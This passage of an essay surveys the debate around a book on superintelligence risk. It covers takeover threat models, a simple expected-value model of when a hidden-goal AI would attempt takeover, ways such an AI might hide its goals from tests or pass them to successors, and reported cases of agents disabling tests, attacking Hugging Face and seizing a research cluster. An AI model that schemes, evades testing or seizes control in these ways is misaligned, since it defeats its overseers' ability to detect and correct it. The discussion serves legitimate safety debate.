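So the question is how likely they are to fail, and the book's defenders have said less about that. Another commenter pointed out that a machine built in America usually works in Australia, and wrote that arguments this abstract don't establish that the risk is high for AI. One defender thought it obvious that an AI able to win has an incentive to defect that a weaker one lacks, but admitted having little more to offer and called the disagreement "a brute difference in intuition".

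The reward model used to train a chatbot is an imperfect stand-in for what people want. A little training with it improves the chatbot's answers, but too much can make them worse even though they score well. Methods can therefore work at one scale and fail at a larger one, as a reader told Barak. Barak agreed, but replied that developers would be able to see things getting worse.

Barak's argument also has a gap. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the *AI 2027* scenario, agreed that progress would be fairly continuous but expected it to be fast. In the discussion under Barak's post, he asked for examples of failures that would come before the first unrecoverable one and resemble it closely enough for developers to learn how to prevent it. Barak, who was short of time, replied that the scenario's timing was too aggressive and that successive models would differ less than they do in the scenario, but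 he gave no examples. Without them, his argument shows that there will be failures to learn from, but not that developers will learn enough from them to prevent an unrecoverable one.

It also assumes that dangerous AI will be a scaled-up version of current models. Barak says that if dangerous AI needed a completely different approach, we should expect it later and worry less about the current approach. But it could still arrive within a decade or so, as Byrnes forecasts, and by then lessons from LLMs might no longer apply.

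### When would a hostile AI show itself?

Whether failures grow visibly depends partly on how long an AI with hidden goals would wait before attempting a takeover. As a simple model, suppose the AI values success at 1, failure at 0 and leaving things as they are at w. If an attempt would succeed with probability p, its expected value is p, so the AI should try only if p is greater than w.

A model that expects its developers to replace it next month with one that has other goals has little to lose by trying to take over now. If it sees only a 5% chance of getting what it wants by waiting, it would try even at very poor odds. Most such attempts would fail, and the world would get plenty of warning. A model that sees a 90% chance that a like-minded successor will succeed would wait.

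Barak thinks the second case is improbable. It requires a model that cares only about taking over the world, regards later models as allies and does nothing until one of them is ready. An AI that already ran a company could use it to pursue its goals at once, and he expects systems with covert goals to do harm on a growing scale. One reader replied that an AI clever enough to cause moderate harm would see that people would then shut it down, so it would cause none and would try to pass on its goals through the training data it wrote for its successors. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 do not fully match either account, since they made sacrifices for one another but left their plans on a message board where investigators could read them.

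Developers might try to provoke an early attempt. In one commenter's example, an AI's estimate of its own chance of success rises by one percentage point a day, and developers trick a test copy into believing that its chance is 5 points higher than it is. If the AI acts once its estimate reaches 23%, the test copy acts on day 18, when its real chance is 18%, and the developers will probably survive and learn something. If the AI waits until its estimate reaches 99%, the test copy acts on day 94 and has a 94% chance of winning. The test is reasonably safe only if the AI is willing to act at low odds, and the developers wouldn't know in advance whether it was. They might not know its real chances either.

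Researchers may also end up studying the wrong systems. Another commenter described a hypothetical case in which AIs above some level of ability, X, can reliably hide their goals, but takeover becomes possible only at a much higher level, Y. Researchers could then catch and study only AIs below X, while their methods would have to work all the way up to Y. If a new kind of training removed every sign of scheming from a model just below X, researchers couldn't tell whether the model had stopped scheming or become better at hiding it. Barak agreed that this is one of the harder problems to study. He still thinks researchers can learn something useful from current and upcoming models, even if what they learn is that the problem is getting worse.

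One of his co-authors on scheming research was less hopeful about visible failures. As models get better at recognising tests and companies train away the misbehaviour they notice, the observed rate should fall towards zero, "and it will seem like progress". Other commenters expect companies to patch each problem until the model is usable, then scale it up with the remaining faults harder to detect.

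Patches may also make failures rarer without reducing the harm a single failure can do. Suppose agents carry out 100,000 tasks a day, and better training cuts the chance of a serious failure on each from one in 1,000 to one in a million. Serious failures drop from 100 a day to one every ten days. The record looks a thousand times better, but if the agents have meanwhile gained control of more important systems, a single failure can do more damage than before. This weakens Barak's assurance that growing danger would produce an obvious series of growing accidents, though it doesn't refute him, since he allows that people may explain the warnings away.

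### Does the argument need a sharp break?

Clara Collier made a similar objection to the book in *More Was Possible* (2025), a review for the magazine *Asterisk*. She takes the danger of superintelligent AI seriously, but she disputes the claim that humanity gets only "one shot". She argued that it rests on an unstated premise, that existing AIs differ so much from a superintelligence that studying them can't teach us anything. She thinks there will be more than one chance if progress is continuous, even if it is fairly fast. The book's case would therefore need an argument for a sudden leap in ability, but by her count the idea gets two sentences in the introduction. She also recalls that Yudkowsky once expected AI to spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, and points out that it has spent years there.

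In a LessWrong rebuttal to Collier, Max Harms of MIRI wrote that the argument needs no such leap. The takeover story in the book deliberately features an AI that can't improve itself much and doesn't become vastly superintelligent until after humans have lost control. He also argued that having only one chance doesn't make earlier work irrelevant. If astronomers discovered a killer asteroid too late for a second attempt to deflect it, existing spacecraft and knowledge would be useful, but a failed mission would still be fatal. He thinks current alignment research is insufficient but not useless.

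The asteroid example shows that a problem can resemble earlier ones even if it allows only one attempt. Engineers could practise on harmless asteroids, and a method that had deflected ten would probably deflect the eleventh, because an asteroid doesn't behave differently when it threatens Earth. Aligning a superintelligence is harder than this only if the AI changes in some relevant way when it becomes able to win, which suggests why Collier's question matters. Harms thinks the first dangerous system might or might not be the first to put serious effort into scheming, and calls this a hard question.

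Collier then withdrew the claim that the book depends on runaway self-improvement, which she said she had worded too strongly. She still thought that its scenario needs "a pretty radical discontinuity" between the first AI of that kind and earlier ones. In the book's story, a company leaves an AI called Sable to think for sixteen hours overnight, during which it forms a plan to escape its developers' control.

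A defender objected that Sable has the same general abilities as earlier models, only to a greater degree. Collier answered that if Sable only does more of what earlier models did, the authors should accept that lessons from those models would help to contain it. A later reply pointed out that the authors explicitly say Sable's thoughts are not unprecedented, since models had been reasoning about how to avoid retraining since 2024. On this account, Sable differs because it is capable enough to succeed, thanks to three technical advances of roughly the size of those that separate one generation of models from the next.

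The book's answer to Collier's question is that an AI's "deep capabilities" will eventually defeat the "shallow tricks" that companies use to restrain it. Collier replied that this follows from the choice of adjectives and tells us nothing about the world. There is some evidence for the book's claim, however. In late 2022, companies began training chatbots, in English, to refuse requests for methamphetamine recipes. In 2024, users found that asking for forbidden content in Portuguese still helped to get round the training. So a safeguard can fail to carry over even to a request with the same meaning. But this failure was also minor, visible to everyone and something companies could learn from, and Barak expects more failures of that kind.

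Collier's other revision was about certainty. *IABIED Book Review* quotes the book's thesis that if anyone builds a superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques", everyone will die. She said she would agree with a book arguing that the chance of this is unacceptably high. To support the stronger claim, though, the authors have to show that no current plan can work, and gradual progress is a good reason to think one might.

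She also doubts that ability alone determines when Before ends. Whether an AI can take over the world also depends on how people and their own AI systems respond, and on questions that intelligence may not settle quickly, such as those that need months of biological experiments. There could be a wide range of ability in which AI outperforms every expert but still can't defeat everyone by itself. Lawfare's review of December 2025 similarly lists what happens before the first superhuman AI as one of three questions the authors leave open.

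Collier has the stronger argument about certainty. But most of the practical warning still holds under her revised position, because developers could have only one chance at the last step even if the danger is uncertain or arrives gradually.

### Could each generation make the next one safe?

The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of the effective altruism movement, thinks the book skips the most important period, in which AI moves from roughly human ability to strong superintelligence. During that period, he argues, developers would have a much better idea of what the first superintelligences would be like, and huge amounts of AI labour to help with safety research. He would replace the question of whether humans can align a superintelligence with a series of questions: whether humans can align an AI slightly weaker than AGI, whether humans and that AI together can align AGI, and whether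 all of them can align something stronger. The LessWrong post "If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine" also proposes that each generation of AI could help make the next one safe.

Small steps make supervision easier, because a supervisor that is nearly as capable as the system it checks will miss less. The number of steps matters too. If each of 20 handovers has a 99% chance of success, the chance that all of them succeed is 82%, but if each has a 95% chance, it falls to 36%. As with agents on long tasks, being able to repair errors would improve these odds, since a later generation might notice what an earlier one got wrong. But a generation with hidden goals would have a reason to preserve the error.

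Bensinger expects the plan to fail earlier than that. He thinks AIs slightly above human level will fail to solve alignment, lead researchers down unproductive paths, make confident mistakes, or realise that helping is against their interests and sabotage the work. He also thinks an AI too limited to notice that its preferences diverge from ours is probably too limited to do the research.

That last step is doubtful because AI abilities have developed very unevenly. A system might become good at safety research well before it became good at plotting, or the other way round. But his low opinion of AIs as researchers has some support for now. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment were poor judges of their own research, and no program can check whether an alignment method will hold for a superintelligence.

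MacAskill also argues that an AI with the wrong goals need not be catastrophic. If it disliked risk, it might prefer a deal with humans to a gamble on taking over. Suppose it values resources by their square root, and a takeover would bring it 100 units. At a 50% chance of success, the gamble is worth 0.5 × √100, or 5, the same as a guaranteed 25 units. Humans could offer that much. But at a 95% chance, the gamble is worth 9.5, and they would have to offer about 90 units. Bensinger replies that caution restrains an AI only while seizing power is the riskier choice. A very capable AI might consider it riskier to leave people in charge, because they could build a rival. He also sees no reason why it would keep a bargain once it could win. MacAskill accepts that deals might not work, and thinks developers should make sure that they can.

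This exchange was partly a misunderstanding. Bensinger at first thought MacAskill was telling governments to sit back, but MacAskill said he wanted them to have the option of slowing AI down. He has put the risk of an AI takeover at between 1% and 10%, depending on the definition, and favours many partial measures at once. He asked how anyone can be so confident that current work, if it is insufficient rather than irrelevant, will stay insufficient even with AI assistance and extra time.

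Bensinger wrote that gradual progress improves our chances only as much as driving off a 200-foot cliff instead of a 2,000-foot one. He assumes that gradual progress would still be fatal, which MacAskill disputes.

### Can good behaviour count against the argument?

In November 2025 Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu took the complaint about evidence further by calling the position unfalsifiable. They argued that its proponents count bad behaviour by chatbots as support but dismiss good behaviour. Collier had already written that the book's thesis seemed "selectively permeable to evidence".

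Under probability theory, if bad behaviour by chatbots is evidence that current methods would produce a dangerous superintelligence, good behaviour must be evidence against it. Suppose someone gives that hypothesis a 50% chance. They also think chatbots have a 90% chance of misbehaving badly if it is true and a 60% chance if it is false. Misbehaviour should then raise their estimate to 60%, and its absence should lower it to 20%. The two changes can differ in size, but counting one result as evidence while ignoring the other is inconsistent.

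Soares and Yudkowsky's book cites Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023, as an example of AI growing into alien shapes. Sydney tried to break up a reporter's marriage and became hostile when it failed. Collier objected that a jealous ex-girlfriend is hardly alien. She added that companies have since made such hostility extremely rare, even though ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users, and that the book doesn't mention this success.

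Harms doubted that Sydney had human motives. He also denied that current techniques align chatbots reasonably well, pointing to a chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler", users who had developed psychosis, and coding agents that quietly disabled tests. He offered to bet that alignment researchers would not consider alignment solved for present chatbots. But as another reader noted, Collier had claimed only that behaviour like Sydney's was now rare, and none of Harms's examples contradicted that.

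The charge is therefore partly fair. Anyone who uses Sydney to show what AI will want should also report that Sydney-like behaviour nearly disappeared. Harms better defends the examples by treating them as evidence that engineers are far from a mature understanding of alignment. On this view, a company that suppresses bad behaviour without knowing its cause has not removed that evidence. Barak disputes this too, because researchers can often trace misbehaviour to its source. For example, rewarding a model for pleasing users makes it flatter them, and rewarding it for passing tests makes it cheat.

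Proponents could also say that weak AIs misbehave because they can't hide their faults, and that stronger ones will behave well because they can hide theirs. This view is consistent, and it predicts that visible misconduct will increase for a while and then decline. But successful alignment would produce the same decline. If AI reached that stage, good behaviour would be very weak evidence either way, and researchers would need other evidence, such as an understanding of what goes on inside the model.

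Collier's historical complaint is harder to answer. She says Yudkowsky had reached the same conclusion by 2006, when he expected programmers to write AI by hand, so the conclusion can't rest on the fact that companies now grow AI by training. Harms replies that the old argument was similar, because nobody knew how to write down the right values or a process that would arrive at them. Yudkowsky has changed some of his reasoning. He used to warn that an AI might share most human values but miss a few, such as a love of music, and he now thinks current methods are too crude to get even that close. This change shows that he responds to evidence, but so far his conclusion has tended to stay as bleak as before or become bleaker.

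### What proponents say would change their minds

Barak asked directly whether any evidence from current AIs would alter Yudkowsky's expectations or those of the book's other defenders. One defender suggested two observations:

- Models could fail almost never on safety-related tasks within their abilities. They would not lie in their written reasoning, delete users' code, contribute to psychosis, or refuse requests that they should have answered.
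- Researchers could fully understand the workings of GPT-2 Small, the smallest version of OpenAI's 2019 model.

The defender said either would make a substantial difference, but probably wouldn't change their overall view. The first had clearly not happened by the summer of 2026. Another participant warned that it is also a risky test, because researchers who aim for a failure rate of zero will treat every reduction as progress, even if it comes from models hiding their failures better. The second avoids this problem because it tests how well researchers understand a model rather than how the model behaves, but GPT-2 Small is tiny by current standards and far too weak to scheme.

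Yudkowsky has said that he doesn't care which method developers use, as long as they are justified in believing that a powerful AI will not kill literally everyone. Bensinger wants companies to go ahead only when scientists agree that it won't. In these statements, neither man specifies what observations would lead him to that conclusion.

In his reply to Barak in autumn 2025, Kokotajlo said he did not expect any AI to scheme against its own company, take over its data centre and carry on for a while before getting caught. If he did expect such incidents before an AI could succeed in taking over, especially repeated ones, he would think developers had several opportunities to learn how to control systems that strong. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents gained full control of one of its research clusters before staff noticed. This only partly fits the incidents Kokotajlo described, because it happened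 once and the agents were trying to pass a test, with no known plan against the company. It is still closer to what Barak predicted than to what Kokotajlo expected.
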